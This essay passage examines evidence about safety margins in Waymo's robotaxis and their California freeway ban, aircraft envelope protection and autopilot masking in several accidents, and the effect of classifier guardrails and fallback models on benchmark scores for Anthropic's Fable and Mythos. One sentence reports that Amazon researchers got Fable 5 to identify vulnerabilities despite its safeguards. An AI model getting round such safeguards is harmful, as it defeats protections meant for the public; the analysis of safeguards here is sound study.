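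Waymo still can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages, although crashes are more frequent late at night. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human benchmark to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be smaller but still large, at about 74%.

Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven vehicles. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but the study doesn't show how Waymo compares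 with sober, attentive drivers.

The method has also passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, where Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these cities.

It is less clear which system produced that record. Waymo combines miles from all its software and hardware versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyze. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant changes to the cars make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. He also notes that remote staff can help a car in trouble. The record therefore reflects the cars and remote staff together,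 and it includes miles from versions that are no longer in use.

Waymo notes that none of these cities has appreciable snowfall, so the 82% is not evidence of how well Waymo's cars or people drive in snow.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company began offering passengers freeway rides there in November 2025. It later offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company usually expands by running closed-course trials, followed by phased testing on public roads.

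On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from entering such zones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, mentioned restrictions and corrective actions after these incidents. The cars then began returning to freeways, Holt reported on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

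On November 5, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on a freeway in San Francisco, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 through their permits, which it can change or suspend, as it did with those of Waymo's rival Cruise in 2023. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order covers both the deployment and driverless testing permits. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, although the order applied only to California. Its taxis kept running on city streets, and it kept testing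 on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

In ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explained the order by saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people and equipment were at work. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. According to Paoletto, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

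Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with state officials to resume freeway service. It can also cite its crash record as evidence of safety.

The crash record and the DMV's finding can both be right. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, but it puts workers at risk. The absence of injuries is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if there had been ten independent entries without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an entry hurts somebody would be about 26%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The entries were probably not independent. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same place, so the three cars on Route 101 may provide little more evidence than one car would.

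The DMV's choice of restriction also makes sense given how an ODD works. An order to stay out of construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognize them, which they had failed to do. Loba and colleagues' truck has the same weakness when it fails to detect the snow. A freeway ban removes many safe trips along with the dangerous ones, but Waymo can enforce it with a map.

### What the city record could have predicted

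Waymo says it uses a safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, to decide whether a new kind of service is safe before releasing it. It doesn't treat its crash record as proof of that safety, but it says good results on the road build confidence in the process, and confidence that it "will yield similar safety impact results as Waymo expands into new areas." The freeway case tests this inference from existing service to new service.

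Some of what the cars do well in cities should carry over to freeways. There is still no driver who could be drunk, texting or asleep, and the sensors still cover every direction at once. A car that rarely hits anything on a busy street can very likely follow traffic and change lanes on an open freeway.

But much of Waymo's advantage comes from situations that freeways mostly lack. Waymo sorts injury crashes into types and compares each with the human benchmark:

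| Type of injury crash | Expected of humans | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |

The first three types account for about 530 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo calculates its cars avoided, or 63%. Freeways have few intersections, pedestrians or cyclists, but they do have front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's reduction is only 48%. A freeway prediction based on city data should therefore have been lower than 82%, even before allowing for the higher speed. The 48% figure is a rough guide, since it includes crashes in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind.

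Even a careful forecast of this kind would have covered only crashes, so it could not have shown that the cars would drive into freeway closures. City streets have roadworks too, but freeway closures look different, cars reach them at higher speed, and they may block lanes that were open an hour earlier. City driving offers even less practice with traffic breaks. In causal inference terms, there was no overlap between the city driving and these freeway conditions.

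The years of freeway testing should have been a better guide, but their value depends on how many closures the cars met and what happened at each one. If a test driver takes over as the car approaches the cones, the log doesn't show whether the car would have driven into the closed area. Engineers can simulate what it would have done, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

The months after the first pause were also weak evidence that Waymo's corrective actions had worked. Freeway service had run for about six months before the incidents of May 18. If clusters of incidents like that one occurred at random, on average once every six months, and the corrective actions achieved nothing, the chance of getting through the three months or so from late July to early November without another would still have been about 60%. The true chance was probably higher, since Waymo brought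 the service back gradually. To find out sooner whether the fix worked, Waymo needed to send the cars toward many closures on purpose, on a test track or with a specialist ready to brake.

Heyn and colleagues warn that the number of possible scenarios grows dauntingly large when developers widen the context in which a system operates. Adding the single line "freeways" to an ODD also admits night-time lane closures, police traffic breaks and everything else that happens on freeways, unless another line rules it out.

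### Driving at the limits of grip

Autonomous racing removes the speed limit but keeps most of the other restrictions. In November 2025, for example, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League held a race between driverless single-seaters on the city's Formula One circuit, and a team from the Technical University of Munich won. Races like this provide evidence of how well a system can control a car whose tyres are close to sliding, and taxi logs contain very little of that evidence.

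When a car takes a bend of radius r at speed v, its tyres must supply a sideways acceleration of v²/r. Suppose that an ordinary car's tyres can supply 7 m/s² and a racing car's tyres, helped by the air pressing the car down, can supply 20 m/s². On a flat bend with a radius of 100 m, the ordinary car begins to slide at about 59 mph and the racing car at about 100 mph. A self-driving taxi with the ordinary car's tyres uses only 18% of its grip when it takes the same bend at 25 mph. We can't tell from its log whether its software could keep the car on the bend at 55 mph, or regain control after the car hit a patch of oil.

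Racing software has to work near the limit of grip on every lap, so a fast, controlled lap shows that software can handle a car there. It doesn't show that a particular self-driving taxi can do the same, because the taxi has different software, tyres, weight and sensors, and lacks a race car's downforce.

The rest of the task is also much easier on a circuit. Teams can practise every bend in advance, all the traffic goes the same way, and no pedestrians cross the track. Race organizers can also accept a failure rate that a taxi company can't. A team that crashed once every 50 laps of a 5 km circuit, or once every 155 miles, might still win. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles.

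A racing result is therefore evidence of a large margin in only one ability, controlling a car at the limits of grip. More of that skill would not have kept the Waymos out of the closure on Route 101, because they needed to detect that the lane was shut.

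## Flight envelope protection and autopilots

A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, up to a critical angle that is often around 15°. Beyond that angle, the air separates from the wing's upper surface and lift drops, which is called a stall. Airliners stay well below the critical angle on almost every flight, so their flight records contain very little evidence of what happens near it.

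### Speed, load and the reserve in the structure

The load factor is lift divided by weight. It is 1 in steady level flight and rises in a turn, because the wing has to both hold the aircraft up and pull it into the turn. A level turn needs a load factor of 1.15 at 30° of bank and 2 at 60°, where passengers feel twice their normal weight, or 2 g.

At the critical angle, lift grows with the square of speed:

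largest possible load factor = (speed / stall speed)²

The stall speed here is the lowest speed at which the wing can support the aircraft in level flight. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), a 747 whose pilots lost control in 1985 had a stall speed of about 155 knots at its weight that day. With that stall speed, the formula gives the following values, which would be lower in thin air close to the speed of sound.

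| Speed (knots) | Largest load factor the wing can produce |
|---|---|
| 155 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.7 |
| 245 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 3.75 |

Airliners must be strong enough for a load factor of at least 2.5. This 747 would stall before reaching 2.5 at speeds below 245 knots, but at higher speeds a pilot could overload the structure by pulling back too hard. Engineers draw these limits on a V-n diagram, with speed along the bottom and load factor up the side. The permitted region has the stall curve on its left, a flat line at 2.5 along the top and a maximum speed on its right, beyond which the structure may flutter (vibrate with growing force).

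Limit load is the largest load that engineers expect in service, and the structure must carry it without harmful permanent bending. Ultimate load is usually 1.5 times as much, so a limit of 2.5 g corresponds to an ultimate load of 3.75 g. The structure may bend permanently under ultimate load, but it must hold for at least three seconds without breaking. The factor of 1.5 is a safety allowance, added because the true margin is uncertain. It covers weak material, wear and underestimated loads.

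Normal flight never uses this reserve. An airliner that flies in calm air and never banks beyond 30° experiences at most about 1.15 g, whether its wings would break at 3.8 g or 6 g. Manufacturers find the breaking load by loading a wing on the ground until it breaks. When Boeing did this with the 777 in 1995, the wings broke at 154% of limit load, only slightly more than the required reserve.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

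Envelope protection is flight-control software that stops or discourages a pilot from exceeding limits on angle, speed or load. It is common in fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers translate the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces.

Airbus uses hard limits. In "normal law", the usual mode of an A320's flight controls, the computers limit the load factor to 2.5 with the flaps up, the bank angle to 67° and the angle of attack to a value below the stall. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214, US Airways Flight 1549, N106US*, the system does not execute commands that would exceed these limits. Boeing's 777 and 787 use soft limits. The controls become harder to move as the aircraft nears a stall or banks past about 35°, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed the limits.

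Hard limits help most when a pilot has no time for precision. A pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will keep the aircraft from stalling. Without hard limits, the pilot may have only a few seconds to judge how hard to pull to clear the hill without stalling. Pilots can also do damage by overreacting. A gust upset a China Airlines MD-11 near Japan in 1992, and the NTSB found that excessive control deflections made the upset worse. The aircraft lost parts of its elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose.

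The case for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. A pilot about to hit a hillside would accept bent wings to avoid it, but a computer that enforces a 2.5 g limit prevents the pilot from using the reserve between 2.5 and 3.75 g. Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors. In 2008, the computers of a Qantas A330 responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pushing the nose down twice in cruise, which injured more than 100 people.

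### Full back stick over the Hudson

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost nearly all its thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that drives a generator, long before he would have reached that step in the checklist. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), this kept the aircraft in normal law, with its stall protection working.

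Sullenberger glided toward the Hudson River more slowly than he intended. For the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that pilots can normally select. The low-speed voice warning probably stayed silent because the software gave priority to ground-proximity alerts, which sounded 15 times in the last 300 feet.

Below 150 feet, the aircraft was in its high-angle-of-attack protection mode. In this mode, the stick's position sets the angle of attack, and pulling it fully back should produce the maximum, which was 17.5° at that flap setting. Sullenberger held the stick fully back for the last two seconds, but the aircraft touched the water at an angle of attack between 13° and 14°. The NTSB put the unused margin at about 3.5°.

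A damping feature in the control software caused the missing degrees. It counteracts the phugoid, a slow cycle in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes a performance study of the flight that attributes the weakened nose-up response to this damping. The nose rose from 9.5° to 11° above the horizon and then settled back to 9.5°, although the stick was fully back. One contributor objects that damping has no purpose so close to the surface, since the aircraft will touch down before a phugoid can develop.

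Yet the NTSB also states that the aircraft "did provide maximum performance for the weight and configuration at that time." With 3.5° of angle unused, the wing itself could have produced more lift, so "maximum performance" seems to mean the most the aircraft could deliver with its control software working as designed.

It is unclear how much the extra lift would have helped. If it had equaled 10% of the aircraft's weight, it would have slowed the descent by about 3 feet per second for every second it acted. The aircraft hit the water at 12.5 feet per second, while certification assumed 3.5, according to the FAA. Since the stick was fully back for only two seconds and the nose needed time to rise, the damping probably explains only part of the difference.

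Low speed matters more. The FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* lists the captain's difficulty holding his intended speed as a contributor to the high descent rate and fuselage damage. Pilots who later tried the ditching in a simulator knew in advance what would happen, but in 11 of 12 usable runs they still came down at least three times as steeply as the target.

The same protection let Sullenberger pull all the way back without risk of a stall, and everybody on board survived. AVweb's *Saint Sully* describes the writer William Langewiesche's argument that this control system gave the crew an edge they would not have had in a Boeing. The argument is plausible, because a pilot without the protection might have stopped further below the maximum, or gone past it and dropped the aircraft onto the river.

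The pilots did not know that the software could weaken their commands in this way, and Airbus's training did not cover it. In its *Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB called for Airbus operators to expand ground-school training on the protection mode's features that affect pitch response, but it did not ask Airbus to remove the damping.

### A limiter that stayed on

A 2023 business jet accident is a clearer example of a protection that kept the pilots from using performance they needed. Thurber's *NTSB Cites Flight Control Laws in Praetor 500 Accident* describes how an Embraer Praetor 500 met a gust about 160 feet above the ground on its approach to an airport in Georgia. The angle of attack jumped from about 7° to 12.8° in two seconds, and the limiter engaged to prevent a stall. The angle soon fell below 5°, but the limiter stayed on until touchdown, so the pilots could not use about 10°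 of angle of attack.

The limiter would disengage only if the angle of attack was lower, the speed was high enough, and the load factor the pilot commanded stayed within 0.3 g of the actual one for one second. The pilot was moving the stick rapidly back and forth because the aircraft wasn't responding, which kept the last condition from being met. When he finally commanded full nose-up, the elevator moved only about 3° out of a possible 25°. The jet came down at about 1,000 feet per minute, which pushed both main landing gear legs through the tops of the wings but hurt nobody.

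The crew could not tell what was restricting them. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the pilot said that the aircraft did not respond to his control inputs. Thurber reports that the NTSB later reviewed flight data from the operator, Flexjet, and found 43 earlier approaches on which the limiter had engaged. Flexjet said that the crew had been unaware of it every time.

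A limiter can also reserve a larger safety allowance when its designers expect the wing to stall earlier. *Activation of angle-of-attack (AOA) limiter protection during flare, hard landing* (2020), a report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes a flight to Le Bourget with a failure in the system that keeps ice off the wings and tail. The software lowered the angles at which the limiter would engage, and it became active in the flare, just before a hard landing. Lower limits make sense for a wing that may carry ice, but they leave less lift available for landing.

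### An autopilot that ran out of authority

An autopilot can hide a shrinking margin without restricting the pilot. China Airlines Flight 006, a 747, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific on February 19, 1985, when its outer right engine lost power. The left engines then pushed harder than the right ones, so the aircraft turned and rolled to the right. The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left, but it could turn the wheel no further than 22.9° and could not use the rudder, the tail surface pilots rely on after an engine failure.

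The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the flight recorder:

| Time | Wheel turned left | Authority remaining | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 15.9° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 2.9° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° | 0° | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | 0° | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | Almost none | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | Autopilot disconnected | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds covered by the table, the autopilot used all its remaining authority while the bank angle changed by about one degree. The heading drifted by only about 4° in three minutes. The only signs of trouble in the cockpit were the falling airspeed and the position of the wheel, which the captain was neither holding nor watching.

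The pilot was watching the airspeed and disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back, pitched almost 70° nose-down and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew became disoriented in cloud and regained control only at about 9,500 feet.

According to Boeing's training manual, the rudder trim was enough to balance the loss of an outer engine. When the autopilot had no control margin left, the aircraft still had some, which the captain could have used by trimming the rudder.

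The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control," but mainly blamed the captain's failure to monitor his instruments. The table supports both conclusions. The autopilot hid the problem until about 10:13:43. For most of the next minute, the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right that the captain did not notice.

### The structural reserve that the dive revealed

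During the recovery, the recorder registered peaks of 4.8 g and 5.1 g, about twice the 2.5 g limit and well above the ultimate load of 3.75 g. The forces permanently bent the wingtips upward by two to three inches, which was still within Boeing's tolerances. They also tore off large outer sections of the horizontal tail, including the whole left outboard elevator, and broke the catches that held up the landing gear. The 747 then flew to San Francisco and landed. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

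This is a censored observation of the wings' strength, because they withstood the load and could have withstood more. The parts of the tail that broke show where their reserve ended. The comparison with 3.75 g is rough, since the stress on each part depends on the aircraft's weight and how it is distributed, and this aircraft had burned ten hours of fuel. It would also be unwise to treat twice the limit load as generally survivable. In 2001, the tail fin of an American Airlines Airbus A300 was stronger than required, but it broke off at about twice its limit load after the first officer swung the rudder from side to side, and 265 people died.

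The dive is a good argument for soft limits, because a computer that held the pull-out to 2.5 g instead of 5.1 g would have made the radius at the bottom of the recovery curve about 2.7 times as large at the same speed. But a hard limit on bank angle might have stopped the roll near 67° and made such a pull-out unnecessary.

### Ice at Roselawn

Nine years later, on October 31, 1994, another autopilot disconnected when its crew had little chance to recover. An American Eagle ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, had circled near Roselawn, Indiana, for about half an hour in freezing drizzle with drops larger than the certification rules covered. Inflatable strips broke the ice off the front of the wing, but a ridge of ice built up behind them, ahead of the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft.

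As the aircraft descended through about 9,100 feet, the crew retracted the flaps, which raised the angle of attack. When the angle passed 5°, the disturbed air behind the ridge pulled the ailerons over. They swung to 13.4°, nearly their full travel, in about half a second, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled to 77° and began to recover, but the angle of attack passed 5° again, the ailerons swung over a second time, and the crash killed all 68 people on board.

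Roselawn is weaker evidence of gradual masking than the China Airlines dive because the ailerons moved so suddenly. A pilot holding the controls might have felt them change beforehand, but perhaps not early enough. American regulators later prohibited autopilot use in ATRs when crews see signs of severe icing, on the grounds that the autopilot can mask changes in the feel of the controls.

### Why good compensation looks like good health

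The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this mechanism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), two years before the China Airlines dive. An automatic controller corrects for a developing fault, so the quantities that operators watch stay normal until it can no longer compensate. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, because gradual failure in a machine makes a fault harder to notice, even though people usually consider it an advantage.

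In 1990, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the China Airlines dive to argue that the problem was poor feedback, not too much automation. He imagined a captain handing the controls to a human first officer. The first officer would have mentioned that the wheel needed more and more force, and the captain would have looked for the reason. The autopilot did the same work without alerting the captain.

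The safety researcher David Woods calls the broader pattern decompensation, a term from medicine. A patient's heart may beat faster to keep blood pressure normal until it can no longer compensate, and then the pressure collapses. Woods argues that people watching such a system need to know how hard it is working and how much capacity it has left, because its output looks normal until just before it collapses.

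The China Airlines figures support his advice. A warning set at half of the autopilot's authority would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the wheel reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The captain might not have responded, however. He missed a growing bank on an instrument next to the one he was watching, and one alert can silence another, as happened in the Hudson crew's cockpit.

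### When the protections drop out

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from normal law to alternate law, which removed the hard limit on angle of attack when the crew needed it.

The engines and control surfaces still worked, and reliable speed readings returned within about a minute. But the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. In normal law, the computers would have prevented the stall even if he had pulled the stick fully back. He kept commanding mostly nose-up as the angle of attack rose past 40°, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

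The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, which could make the right action seem wrong.

Bainbridge had also warned before this accident that automation leaves people to handle the situations designers could not automate, while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. Airline pilots rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude, and simulators at the time of the accident offered little realistic practice in a full stall. Years of uneventful flights in normal law were therefore poor evidence of how a crew would manage in alternate law.

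### Weighing the masking against the accidents prevented

Hidden margins are a real drawback of envelope protection, but not a strong reason to remove it. The China Airlines 747 and the Roselawn ATR had no Airbus-style hard envelope limits, and it was their autopilots that hid the margin. Air France 447 crashed after losing its main stall protection. Over the Hudson and in Georgia, protections that weakened the pilots' commands contributed to hard landings, but nobody died. These accidents are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that losing control is usually much more dangerous than losing access to a few degrees of angle of attack.

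Airbus's accident figures show far fewer fatal losses of control per flight in jets with envelope protection than in the generation before them. Better displays, engines and training may explain some of the difference. The comparison also doesn't show whether hard or soft limits work better, because the newer group includes Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, which have soft limits.

The number of times a protection engages does not measure how many accidents it prevented. Flexjet's 43 activations overstate the number of stalls avoided, because the limiter engages before the stall and some of the gusts would have passed harmlessly. The activations did give engineers a reason to examine how the limiter behaved after it engaged. Embraer kept the limiter but changed its software in 2025. The limiter can now disengage when the pilot pushes the nose down, and it allows a stronger response while active.

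## Guardrails on AI models

Flight-control software can change a pilot's command before it reaches the aircraft's elevator. A guardrail on an AI model similarly acts between a user's request and the answer, but it can also pass the request to a different model. A guarded model's score therefore depends on the model, the guardrail and sometimes a second model.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, help to separate these effects. They are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), under two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organizations it has vetted. If the two score differently on the same test, the cause must be the safeguards, the way the testers ran the test, or chance.

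### What happens to a request

Requests to Fable go through classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. If the classifiers find nothing, Fable handles the request, but it may still refuse because it is trained to decline some requests.

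When a classifier flags a request, the result depends on how the user reached the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that in the company's apps, a fallback model answers and the app tells the user. At launch, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Developers can reach Fable through a programming interface, which by default blocks the request and returns a reason. They can also switch on a fallback model. Two testers could therefore run the same benchmark on Fable and get different scores because only one had switched on the fallback.

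A safeguard can also let the main model answer but make the answer worse. Anthropic tried this for a few days in June 2026.

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be cautious, so they also flag harmless requests. When harmful requests are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the classifier is quite accurate. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. About 200 of the 210 requests it flags will be harmless. An ordinary coding benchmark contains few or no harmful requests, so nearly everything a classifier flags there is a false alarm.

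### What each outcome does to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The main model would solve 70% of them and the fallback model 50%. The classifier flags 20 tasks, which are no easier or harder than the rest.

| What happens to the 20 flagged tasks | Reported score |
|---|---|
| The main model answers as usual | 70% |
| The fallback model answers | 66% |
| A safeguard spoils half of the main model's correct answers | 63% |
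| The guardrail blocks them and the tester counts them as failures | 56% |
| The guardrail blocks them and the tester leaves them out | 70% |

Leaving out the flagged tasks gives the right score here only because they are typical. If the main model would instead solve 30% of the flagged tasks and 80% of the others, its true score would still be 70%, but a tester who left out the flagged tasks would report 80%. As in the truncated driving log, the hard cases are missing.

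Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights but had very different results in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because it rerouted the requests to Opus 4.8. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block requests instead, it made no progress on the tasks. A reader who saw only that last result might conclude that the model had no hacking ability.

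### Fable and Mythos on the same tests

The clearest comparison comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an AI model does by typing commands into a computer. Many are in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), quotes Anthropic's explanation on its launch page that the gap "reflects the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened." On those tasks, Fable's score partly measured another model's work.

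Some of the 5.1-point gap could be due to chance. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, which makes the standard error of the difference about 2.5 points. The gap is about twice that, so it is probably real, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points. Anthropic's explanation also suggests the gap is real, since the company could see where its safeguards had intervened.

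paddo argues that the benchmark contains no cybersecurity, so the whole loss fell on work that the safeguards were never meant to touch. The descriptions of the tasks don't quite establish that none of them involves security, but the words "less precise" do suggest that many of the interventions were false alarms. The word "earlier" matters too. It seems to mean that Anthropic ran the test with an older version of the classifiers than the one it released. If so, 55.8% understates what Fable 5.1's users get. paddo reports Anthropic's figures for the newer safeguards as 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity and 85% fewer on harmless biology questions.

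Anthropic has published scores for both products in two other cases. The figures for version 5.2 come from its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | Version | Fable | Mythos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 42% | 45% | 3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 5.2 | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 points |

The last gap is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't show that the classifiers had stopped lowering Fable's scores. Terminal-Bench-Science is a different benchmark, with tasks from scientific research, and the classifiers may have flagged fewer of them.

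On the product page for version 5.2, most rows give Fable's score with its safeguards on, but the rows for cybersecurity and protein design give only Mythos's score, such as 76.3% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench. Anthropic labels these scores correctly, but Fable customers with similar tasks would often get an answer from Opus 4.8 (for cybersecurity) or Opus 5 (for biology). Most customers therefore can't use the capability that the Mythos scores measure.

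### When an intervention counts as zero

When Fable's safeguards intervened on a Terminal-Bench task, a fallback model finished it. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 long tasks on a computer desktop, Anthropic gave both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows such as updating customer records, only Fable 5 got zeros for such tasks. Anthropic says these interventions probably lowered the scores.

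Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but the scores are hard to compare because only Fable 5 got a zero whenever a safeguard intervened. If the two models were equally capable, the safeguards would have had to stop Fable 5 on about 46% of typical tasks to explain the whole difference, since 54% of 31.4 is about 17. That seems high for business workflows, so much of the gain is probably real. To separate the improvement in capability from the effect of the scoring change, a reader would need to know how many tasks the safeguards stopped.

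### The fallback mixture formula

When a fallback model finishes the flagged tasks, the score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − f) m + f b

Here f is the share of tasks that the guardrail reroutes, m is the main model's score, and b is the fallback model's score. If the guardrail blocks requests and the tester counts them as failures, b is zero.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during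 routine coding and debugging.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, runs a software engineering benchmark called APEX-SWE. Fable 5 scored 65.5% on it in June and 54.8% in July, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If rerouting explains the whole drop, then

54.8 = (1 − f) × 65.5 + f × 45.3

which gives f = 10.7 / 20.2, or about 0.53. The new classifier would have had to send about half of the tasks to Opus 4.8. If it had blocked the tasks and Mercor had scored them as failures, b would be zero and f would be only 10.7 / 65.5, or about 0.16.

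Mercor gave no cause for the drop, so both figures are conditional. Some of the drop could be due to chance or to changes in how Mercor ran the test. Fable 5 already had classifiers in June, so the June score may also include some rerouting, in which case m would be higher than 65.5%.

A share of 53% is possible even though Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure was an average over all of Fable's users, before the new classifier. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in July writers and analysts barely noticed the classifier, while developers whose work came close to security ran into it constantly. A coding benchmark resembles those developers' work, so the average over all users is a poor guide to the benchmark score.

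### Why rerouted tasks are rarely typical

The calculation for APEX-SWE also assumes that the rerouted tasks are as hard as the others, for both models. Without that assumption, the formula becomes

drop in score = f × (main model's score on the rerouted tasks − fallback model's score on the same tasks)

f could then be as low as 11% for the 10.7-point drop, if Fable would have solved every rerouted task and Opus 4.8 solved none. It could be as high as 90% if Fable's lead on the rerouted tasks was only about 12 points, and Fable would have solved all the remaining tasks and Opus 4.8 none. Any value in between is also consistent with Mercor's three scores, so the scores alone are weak evidence of how often the classifier intervened.

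A classifier flags requests based on their content, so the requests it flags are unlikely to be typical. A cybersecurity classifier will flag tasks about memory errors and network access much more often than tasks about web page layout, and models may differ in how good they are at each. In Terminal-Bench-Science, each model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20% on about two thirds of the tasks. On a benchmark like that, rerouting five tasks could lower Fable's score by nearly five tasks' worth or by almost nothing, depending on which five were rerouted.

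Long tasks are also more likely to trigger a classifier, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier flags 0.5% of steps at random, a task with 10 steps has a 5% chance of at least one flag, and a task with 250 steps has a 71% chance. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, in which models rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The fallback model handled under 1% of the steps, but it handled at least one step in 72% of the attempts.

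That result also makes f ambiguous, because it is below 0.01 when counted by steps and 0.72 when counted by attempts. If Fable took 249 steps in an attempt and Opus 5 took one, the score reflects both models. It is probably close to what Fable would have scored alone, unless Opus 5's step decided the outcome. If each flag had ended the attempt instead, the same classifier could have ruined most of the results.

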